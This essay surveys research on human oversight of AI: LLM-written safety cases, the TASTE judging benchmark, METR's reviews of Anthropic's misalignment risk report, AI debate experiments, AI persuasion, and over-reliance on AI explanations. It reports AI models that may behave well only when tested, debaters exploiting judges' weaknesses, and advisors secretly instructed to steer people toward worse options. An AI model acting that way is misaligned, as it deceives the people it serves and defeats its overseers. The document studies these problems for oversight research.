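A safety case for a complicated machine can contain hundreds of claims, and engineers have to revise it whenever the machine changes. Language models could write and revise much of it. A 2025 comparison by Odu and colleagues found the models' safety cases "relatively good" but not good enough to certify critical systems without human involvement (cited in Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026, *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*).

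Models can also look for defeaters, which may suit them better, since an engineer can discard a bad objection more safely than a bad argument for safety. Rohlinger and colleagues studied 171 defeaters that a model had written for an earlier project by Viger and colleagues. Some concerned the 317-element safety case for an adaptive cruise control system for cars. The others concerned the 506-element safety case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from its own beam.

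Two safety experts rated three parts of each defeater: what the flaw was, where in the case it occurred and why it mattered. A part scored 0 if it was missing or unacceptable, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One objection about the collider was that the case relied entirely on a single system to detect dangerous beam losses. It scored 2 for what the flaw was and 2 for where it occurred, but only 1 for why it mattered, because its explanation was only an assumption that the detector might fail.

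The ratings look encouraging until one compares the experts. For the 75 cruise control defeaters, one expert gave the top score for "why" 55 times and the other gave it 50 times. But they gave the same score to only 42 of the 75, or 56%. Two people who handed out the same scores at random would have agreed about 57% of the time, simply because both gave so many top scores. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

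$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.56 - 0.57}{1 - 0.57} \approx -0.02$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The experts agreed more on the other parts, but their highest kappa was 0.44, on where the cruise control flaws occurred. They may both have been right that most of the explanations were good, but they disagreed about which ones.

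More important, the scale doesn't measure whether a defeater is real. The objection about the beam detector is specific enough to check, but an engineer would have to find out whether there is a backup detector. The scores therefore can't show how many real defeaters the model found, how many it invented or how many it missed. An engineer who has to reject fifty invented defeaters to find five real ones may start rejecting objections without much thought.

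Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to predict the ratings, using the defeaters on which the experts had agreed. Its average score was 0.84 out of 1, and it agreed with the individual experts more consistently than they agreed with each other. The program may save reviewers time, but it also reproduces any mistake the two experts share. Some of the features it uses compare the wording of a defeater with the wording of the safety case, so it could treat a warning about a hazard as irrelevant because the case never mentions that hazard.

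A hazard is also different from a flaw in an argument. As Rohlinger and colleagues report, Graydon argued in 2025 that this kind of research often redefines defeaters as hazards or failure conditions, so a general search for defeaters may not replace ordinary safety analysis. "The radar could fail" is a reasonable concern about almost any cruise control system, but it doesn't necessarily show a flaw in the argument, which may already cover radar failure.

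*LLMs as Judges* (2025) has language models review the safety case itself, guided by formal rules. Earlier projects had used models only to write cases and find defeaters. Such rules can require, for instance, that every claim has support, but the Nimrod's reviewers would have needed to know whether the support was any good.

### Judging proposals without a right answer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gives a better idea of how well current models judge open-ended work on safety. It asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. These questions have no answer key, so it scored the models by how often they agreed with experienced human researchers.

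Even the human researchers had trouble agreeing with each other. The model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, their estimated agreement was 53%. Afterward, it rose to 68% for the preferences they felt strongly confident about. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

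The final test kept only confident preferences in which the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. Estimated human agreement on these pairs was 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred answer 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

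With 92 pairs, a model that guesses every time will usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result is only weak evidence of judgement. Baig and colleagues report that almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, and that the test has too few pairs to show much about which model is better. They think future models could match the human researchers.

The comparison may be unfair to both the human researchers and Fable 5. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that Fable 5 had done very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each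 one answers it. A reviewer with this habit could approve a safety case because it answers the question on the form, even if that is the wrong question.

Reviewing a safety case differs from choosing between research proposals because the reviewer can check a claim against evidence. But the reviewer also has to decide which weaknesses matter most, and experts' opinions are the only available standard for judging that decision.

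### What AI developers argue about their own models

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of reward-based training. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new and complicated behaviour.

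OpenAI's guidelines also require someone from another team to write a dissent report, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The report's writer looks for weaknesses in the safety case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a plan for pausing the affected runs.

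The dissent report is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase, and it gives someone a reason to look for errors. But the Nimrod project also had an independent adviser. The dissenter has to read and understand the evidence, and be able to criticize a colleague's work. OpenAI's arrangement at least leaves a written objection for senior leaders to read.

Anthropic publishes a similar document. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August argues, among other things, that there is little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The argument has eight main claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely.

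Four sub-claims support claim 3, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. None is worded more strongly than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", yet together they support "very unlikely". Whether this is reasonable depends on how independent they are. For example, with invented numbers, someone might start with a 50% probability of hidden misalignment and judge each line of evidence to be twice as probable if the model is not misaligned. Four independent lines would cut the probability of misalignment to 6%, but four that repeated the same information would cut it only to 33%.

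The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, a limitation that could affect more than one line. A model that behaves well only during tests would make tests of the current models misleading, and could also make experience with earlier models look more reassuring than it should. The report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, but the TASTE results are a reason to give such a review little weight.

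Outside reviewers are therefore important. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report from February 2026 and judged that the section on AI doing AI research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It later issued an updated review to account for changes that Anthropic planned to make. For the August report, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on the same subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

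METR had less information when it assessed the argument about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their October review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, and these changes did not affect the conclusions.

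Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

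METR's agreement with Anthropic depends mostly on the report's claims about what the models can't do, such as claim 1, and much less on claim 3. A reader who sees only that METR agreed could easily take this as approval of the whole argument. The support from claims about what models can't do will weaken as models become more capable. If a later model could do serious damage covertly, Anthropic would need much better evidence that the model wouldn't try to, or that someone would stop it.

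## Human judges listening to AI systems debate

If AI systems come to know far more than their reviewers, few people will be able to write a good dissent report. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI system find the faults instead. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who knows less than either of them picks the winner. The person judges the arguments without the formula that an argumentation framework would use to decide which ones stand.

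The three researchers meant these debates as a way to train AI. The winner of each debate would get a reward, so the systems would learn to argue in whatever way convinces the judge. This would produce honest systems only if honest arguments tend to win. The proposal depends on what they call their central claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

### How a debate is supposed to work

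Suppose a judge asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. The first answers Alaska and the second answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it. The first system then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one system has no argument left that it expects to change the judge's mind.

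The judge doesn't hear most of what people could say about Alaska or Bali. Each system picks the objection it predicts will most weaken the other's case, so in theory one short exchange can stand in for all the possible ones. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can see who wins.

Debate can also break a long argument into pieces small enough for the judge to check. Suppose a debater says that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. The debater has to say how many are below 500 and how many are above, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. The opponent points to a half with a wrong count, the debater splits that half again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

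More generally, let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) be 1 if the judge sides with the first debater after hearing the question *q*, the first debater's statement *x* and the opponent's reply *y*. The first debater can be sure of winning if

$$\exists x \, \forall y \;\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

which means that some statement survives every possible reply. Longer debates add more alternating moves. Irving and colleagues show that with enough moves and perfect play, a judge who can only do quick calculations can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. This class includes working out who should win a game of Go with a limited number of moves, which is far beyond what such a judge is thought able to do alone.

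The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can show whether debate works with people.

### Stories that the judges couldn't read

The first successful experiments gave the debaters an artificial advantage in knowledge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult questions about science fiction stories, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. Only the debaters could read the whole story. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, so nobody could invent a quotation. On average, the judge saw only 3.5% of the story.

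The debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team, standing in for more capable future AI systems. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. The adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The judge could question the adviser, but there was no opposing debater to point out what the adviser had left out.

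In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with language models as debaters. One of their questions was about two children in a story, Eddie and Teena, who go for a hike. The right answer was that they look for uranium and find none, and the wrong answer was that Eddie teaches Teena about isotopes on the way. The debater for the wrong answer quoted a long passage in which Eddie does explain how scientists make elements radioactive. The opponent replied that this conversation takes place at dinner after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking for the explanation. The judge chose the right answer with 85% confidence.

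Every quotation in that debate was genuine, but the claim about when the conversation happened was false. A judge who heard only the first debater would have had little reason to doubt that claim.

| Judges and debaters | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges, human debaters (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Human judges, GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
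| Human judges, GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges, GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Michael and colleagues did not test judges without help, but their judges' opening estimates were nearly always close to 50–50.

The advantage of debate disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. It repeated quotations it had already used and rarely answered its opponent's points. It was also worse than people at misleading judges. When a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time if the adviser was GPT-4 and 60% if it was a person. The advantage returned when Khan and colleagues used a newer model, had it write 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive one.

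Two experiments in 2022 had found no benefit from debates of one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports three explanations that Michael and colleagues gave for why their results differed: their debates were longer, their judges could ask questions, and their judges couldn't read the story at all, whereas the earlier judges could read it briefly. The third explanation looks most likely, because Khan and colleagues found that letting human judges ask questions made no difference to their accuracy, and later tests with AI judges found no benefit from extra rounds.

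Those later tests also show that debate's advantage over judging alone depends largely on the hidden text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models as judges on nine sets of questions. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every set. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, most judges also did better with debate than alone, but they did best when they read the article themselves. On questions with no hidden text, such as mathematics and logic, judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better with debate than alone.

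### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on Covid-19, a subject on which people, unlike those judging the debate about Eddie and Teena, already had opinions. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views about Covid-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Each judge gave an answer, heard either two GPT-4o debaters or one adviser, and answered again. The researchers scored the answers using labels that experts had checked against scientific papers.

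| Judges | Right before and after a debate | Right before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical views | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |

Both groups gained seven points from debate. The single adviser made the mainstream judges worse but helped the sceptics. The difference between the sceptics' results with debate and with the adviser could be due to chance.

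Judges often over-relied on the adviser, accepting the wrong answer in 144 of the 230 sessions (63%) where the adviser argued for it. They under-relied on it less often, rejecting the right answer in 35 of the 218 sessions (16%) where the adviser argued for that. Some of the judges who accepted a wrong answer had started with the right one. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, and the judge switched in 71 of them. Debates also exposed every judge to a case for the wrong answer, but judges gave up only 12% to 20% of their right first answers, depending on how confident they had been.

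The largest recent study with human judges is less clear than its headline result suggests. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, with no text hidden from the judges to quote from. Judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate and went from 51% to 49% with one adviser.

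The debate group had started well below 50%, so its judges would have gained nine points by guessing at random. The final scores of 58% and 49% are a fairer comparison, but with fewer than 100 judges in each of these groups, the gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. The study supports Rahman and colleagues' result only modestly.

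AI models were less dependable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This fits Kenton and colleagues' results and would explain why debate helped people more than it helped models that probably already knew many of the facts.

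### Whether skill at persuasion helps the truth

In 2018, the year AI debate was first proposed, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* asked whether people could judge a debate accurately if the debaters were much better than them at persuasion and deception. Later experiments give some support to both optimists and sceptics.

The best evidence for the optimists comes from Khan and colleagues, who compared debaters of different skill. More persuasive models were better at arguing for either answer, but their advantage was greater when they argued for the right one. AI judges therefore became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. When the judges instead heard a single adviser, with no skilled opponent to expose its false claims, they became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive.

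Kenton and colleagues also found that the right answer was usually easier to defend. But on questions without a hidden text, this advantage didn't clearly grow as the debaters improved, and stronger debaters raised judges' accuracy only a little.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks could win debates. They had 369 people judge debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to make them longer, add jargon, include logical fallacies or dwell on information that the judge had seen first. The rewrites kept the same facts, except that the longer versions added a supporting reason. The tricks moved judges 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them (95% confidence interval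 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show which tricks worked.

The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI models and pushed none of them the other way. These tricks may therefore work better than average, though a system trained to win debates would also keep whatever worked. Carro and colleagues cite recent work in which debaters did learn to exploit the weaknesses of an AI judge, but also a study in which debate training made models less likely to game their rewards.

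Judges in the detective study were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order was always the same within each story. The comparison is therefore between two stories and two others, and one pair may have been harder. The two figures average about 52%, hardly better than guessing, even though the judges had heard both sides. The cases were difficult because the innocent suspect was the one earlier readers had suspected most.

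One reply to the sceptics is that judges can learn to resist tricks. Judges who correctly identified the side using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, but only 30% identified it. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who wrote about other things. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that directs them to the evidence. This might help, but the difference in accuracy may instead arise because careful readers are more likely to mention physical evidence.

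Another reply is to use several judges. Khan and colleagues found that combining up to six people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The gain was much smaller in Carro and colleagues' study, where individual judges were right about 61% of the time after a debate and weighted voting by small groups reached 65%. Voting corrects mistakes that judges make independently, but it doesn't help when most of them fall for the same trick.

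### Flaws in arguments too long to inspect

In the example about prime numbers, the honest debater can always find the false half because it can count the primes itself. In other debates, it may not be able to find the error. Suppose its opponent presents a thousand-step calculation that leads to a false conclusion. The honest debater may have good reason to think the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step. It then has nothing specific to show the judge, who may reasonably side with the opponent. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

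The original theory avoided this difficulty by allowing the honest system an amount of computation that could grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, one of size 50 takes about a million billion. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed new rules under which the honest system can always win in a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest system takes exponentially many. If that polynomial is *n*², for example, a problem of size 50 takes only 2,500 steps. Carro and colleagues mention another set of rules, from 2025, designed specifically for obfuscated arguments.

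These mathematical results assume idealised debaters and judges. They show that an honest debater doesn't have to lose to a long argument, but not that a real model will find the flaw in one or that a person will recognise it. Honest debaters miss decisive evidence even when the debate is about a short story. When human judges chose the wrong answer after one of Khan and colleagues' debates, the debater arguing for the right answer had used poor quotations in 67% of cases. A more capable model might choose better quotations, but flaws in its opponent's argument would be harder to catch if the opponent were more capable too.

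### Values and forecasts

In the story experiments, the story's text determines the right answer, and a program confirms that the quotations are real. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did worse when debaters could argue but not quote, because the debater on the wrong side could invent a different story. Irving and colleagues had already noted this limit. If one debater says a coin landed heads and the other says tails, a debate is useless unless somebody can show the judge the coin.

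A judge cannot check a forecast against an outcome that has not happened yet. Two systems debating whether unemployment will rise next year can quote past statistics accurately and still leave the judge with no way to tell who is right. In a dispute about values, such as whether a city should close a street to cars, the debaters may agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do.

A defender of debate can reply that most such disputes also involve facts. In the holiday example, the judge supplies the preference for warm weather, and the debaters supply the facts about passports. Debaters could settle how much traffic the closure would divert, and leave the judge to decide whether the closure is worth it. Khan and colleagues expect debaters in other subjects to use other kinds of evidence, such as trusted publications, simulations or experimental data.

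This works only if the debaters let the judge decide what matters. Michael and colleagues warn that a system might persuade a judge to accept a framing of the question that leads to an answer against the judge's own interests. If the debate about the street covers only journey times, a judge who cares most about children's safety may not notice that safety never came up. An opponent could raise it, but only if doing so seemed likely to help its own side.

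None of these experiments tested debates about values or forecasts. Even the Covid-19 study, which covered a divisive subject, used claims with known answers. Researchers could score debates about forecasts by waiting for the outcome, but there is no similar way to score a judgement about values.

### When the judge hears only one side

Most people who use AI consult one system at a time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer is in the same position as a judge with a single adviser. The single-adviser experiments therefore resemble ordinary use more closely than the debates do, but their advisers were assigned the wrong answer half the time, which makes them far less reliable than a good current model.

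A more reliable adviser would make fewer mistakes, but people might find them harder to catch. In one part of Kenton and colleagues' study, the adviser chose which answer to defend and picked the right one for 71% to 88% of the questions, depending on the type of question. The AI judges found it about equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong. When one side in a debate could choose its answer too, judges were much better at noticing wrong choices, but they also rejected more of the right ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people overseeing an AI system they knew was usually right, describes giving them useful help as far from simple.

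Current systems are also very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. The human experts included professional canvassers and debaters who had competed at world championships. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts could choose their topics, research them in advance, practise for hours and compete for £1,000 bonuses. AI was also more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

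The models' advantage seems to come from supplying more information more quickly. In a summary for Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg reports that the advantage disappeared when the researchers slowed the models to human speed and limited their messages to human length. Even then, according to the paper, the experts matched the models only after coaching. A person who receives a dozen factual claims in a few seconds can't check them all, and may reasonably take their number as a sign that the case is strong.

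The experiments measured how much AI changed people's views, but not whether it moved them towards the truth. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested this. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to persuade of a falsehood, but when people were unsure, models were as persuasive arguing for false claims as for true ones. True claims also had a smaller persuasive advantage over false ones when AI made them than when people did. Confidence did not reliably protect people from error, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

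For someone who hears only one side, a convincing case from an AI system is weak evidence that its conclusion is true. The person would do better to check a few of the claims independently, or ask another system for the best case against the conclusion. Asking another system provides the main advantage of debate, though that system may share the first one's mistakes.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results are much less informative about debates between two AI systems, because both debaters would have the same speed and persuasive skill. The experiments on debate also limited the length of arguments, to 150 words a turn in Khan and colleagues' study. An AI system that easily persuades people in private conversation may have less of an advantage when an opponent answers it. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters. But Llama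 3.1 dates from 2024, so its even record may be due more to the model's age than to having an opponent.

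## AI advice that comes with written reasons

When a language model gives advice, it usually adds a few paragraphs of reasons. Unlike in a debate, no second system argues the other side. The reasons give the reader something to check, which a bare "reject this proposal" does not, but they can also persuade the reader to follow advice that is wrong. Several experiments have tested which effect is stronger.

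### Screening health proposals

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs competitions for start-ups that tackle social problems. Its staff screen out about half the entries before outside judges see them. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on this screening with 48 of the 531 proposals entered in a 2024 competition on fair access to health care.

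Screeners required every proposal to meet five criteria. Three concerned facts, such as whether the team had at least built a prototype. The other two, which the staff considered matters of opinion, were whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

GPT-4 assessed each proposal on every criterion and recommended passing 20 of the 48. The researchers then randomly assigned 228 people to screen proposals under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's verdicts alone, or with the verdicts and a rationale of about 200 words for each criterion. The screeners made 3,002 decisions in total. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes all 228 as experienced evaluators, but only 72 were MIT Solve staff, judges or affiliates. The other 156 were students and recent graduates.

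The table shows how often the screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's. The first column of figures shows agreement when the screeners had not seen GPT-4's verdict.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI help | Bare verdict | Verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a matter of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |

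Adding reasons made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a matter of opinion. Unaided screeners seldom shared these verdicts. The verdicts are also the hardest to check, because a screener can't look up whether a proposal is "good enough" the way they can look for a prototype in the application. The experts were swayed about as much as the students.

The extra agreement did not lead to better decisions. When Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' choices with outside judges' ratings, people who had seen verdicts without reasons selected better proposals than those who had seen verdicts with reasons or had no AI advice. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both AI groups did better than unaided screeners. Wright quotes the newest version as finding an improvement only from verdicts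 without reasons. The versions differ on whether a verdict with reasons is better than no AI at all, but adding reasons did not improve on the verdict alone in any of them.

The newest version also compares screeners' decisions with those of an expert panel, which had four members according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), a company blog post. GPT-4's reasons made screeners stricter. When GPT-4 wrongly recommended rejection, screeners who saw its reasons were less likely to overrule it, so they rejected more proposals that the panel would have let through. They also let through fewer that the panel would have rejected.

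This is how compliance can rise without any gain in accuracy. Let *a* be the share of the AI's verdicts that are right. If reasons raise acceptance of right verdicts by *x* percentage points and of wrong ones by *y*, the share of correct decisions changes by

$$a x - (1-a)y$$

Suppose the panel agreed with half of GPT-4's rejections on matters of opinion, and reasons made people 12 points more likely to accept any such rejection, right or wrong. People would gain 6 points from accepting more of the right rejections and lose 6 from accepting more of the wrong ones. The same 12 points would improve decisions overall if the panel had agreed with more than half of the rejections, and worsen them if it had agreed with fewer.

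The 3,002 decisions covered only 48 proposals, so the findings on quality could depend on a few proposals that GPT-4 misjudged. Screeners also had two and a half minutes per proposal, while most people would need about four minutes to read five 200-word rationales alone. The experiment is good evidence about people screening applications quickly, but much weaker evidence about a committee that can spend an afternoon on each.

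Lane and colleagues used mouse clicks to infer how the screeners spent their time. When GPT-4 gave reasons for rejecting a proposal on factual grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. When it gave only a verdict on a matter of opinion, those who clicked more were more likely to agree with it. The researchers suggest that people given only a verdict went to the proposal to find out what was wrong, while those given written reasons thought this unnecessary. But they couldn't assign people to click more, and screeners who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more to look for support.

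MIT Solve also used an AI tool in its own screening. According to MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, the tool estimated each application's chance of passing and sorted it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review".

### Good arguments for false conclusions

Errors are easier to score with news headlines, because researchers can establish in advance which ones are true. Danry and colleagues (2025) collected 20 judgements of headlines from each of 589 people, 11,780 in all. An AI system classified the headlines as true or false, sometimes wrongly, and could add an explanation. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and misled them more than a wrong label alone. An earlier account of the work was released as *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024).

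Explanations that were logically invalid persuaded people less. For example, an AI system might call the invented headline "Town bans bicycles from its main street" true because many people in the town own bicycles. Even a reader who knows nothing about the town can see that this is no reason to believe in a ban. The system might instead write that the council's new traffic rules ban bicycles and that the rules apply to the main street. If both statements were true, the headline would be too, so the reader would have to find out whether the council made such a rule before rejecting the explanation.

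Training in logic should help people resist explanations whose conclusions don't follow from their premises, but not valid explanations that rest on made-up premises. A language model can invent a missing premise as easily as an analyst can add "whatever the regulator approves is safe" to an argument about a drug.

A bad recommendation can also feel like good advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment with 233 people that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues published in September 2026. Before and after consulting an AI advisor, participants rated four options for an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Some advisors had a hidden instruction to promote one of the worse options. These advisors multiplied the odds that people would prefer a worse option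 by roughly five to eight, a shift of up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

Between 76% and 87% of participants still called the misaligned advisors helpful. The neutral advisor scored higher, at 97.5% for financial decisions, so participants may have sensed that something was wrong with the misaligned ones. No advisor gave a recommendation without reasons, so the experiment can't show how much of the shift was due to the reasons.

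### Right advice for the wrong reason

An AI system can give correct advice with a wrong explanation, and the person may remember the explanation. Suppose it correctly warns a walker not to eat a red mushroom "because all poisonous mushrooms are red". The walker avoids that mushroom, but may later eat a poisonous white one, believing it is safe. Under all the usual definitions, accepting the warning isn't over-reliance, because the warning was correct.

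In *Don't be Fooled*, a study with 160 participants, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) found that when correct AI advice came with an incorrect explanation, people picked up faulty reasoning. They did worse at the task both while working with the AI and afterwards without it.

Most studies would miss this harm because they end once the participant has accepted or rejected the advice. The harm matters most when people use AI to learn a job they will later do or supervise themselves. An organisation that checks only whether its AI's verdicts are right could be training its staff badly.

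### Why people go along with it

One of several mechanisms researchers have proposed is automation bias, which BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes as a tendency to be less vigilant when working with machines. It can occur even when the machine gives no reasons. In the screening experiment, verdicts without reasons raised overall agreement with GPT-4 by 19 points, and adding reasons raised it by only two more. The verdicts alone also improved decisions, so some of that agreement was sensible and the 19 points are not a measure of bias.

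Clearer evidence comes from experiments in which the AI is always wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions, chosen so that the AI would get them wrong, and let them decline to answer. People without AI often declined, but hardly anyone did when AI advice was available, whether they had asked for it or it appeared on the screen. People with AI answered more questions than those without it, but they were right only about a third as often and were nearly twice as confident.

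The worry about over-reliance is older than today's language models. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 research, discussed in HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, recruiters disengaged from the task when they had AI help.

Another proposed mechanism is that people take fluent writing as a sign of competence. In the screening experiment, Lane and colleagues found that agreement with GPT-4 depended on how persuasive its rationales were and how consistent across the five criteria. Consistency is weak evidence that the rationales are correct, because the same model wrote all five and could repeat one misreading of the proposal in each. But Danry and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of this theory, in which only fluency matters, because invalid explanations worked less well than valid ones.

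Specialists also adopt a model's arguments. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (the study of what causes what) to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible methods or interpretations. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. Participants didn't know about the coin flips.

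Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant it had no influence. The four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half felt the recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

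Both options were defensible each time, so this isn't over-reliance in the usual sense, and an individual analyst who goes along with the agent may lose nothing. The danger is that thousands of analysts could use the same model and favor the same options, while their reports look like independent confirmation. Herdağdelen and colleagues also can't tell whether people followed the agent because its arguments persuaded them or because doing so was less work.

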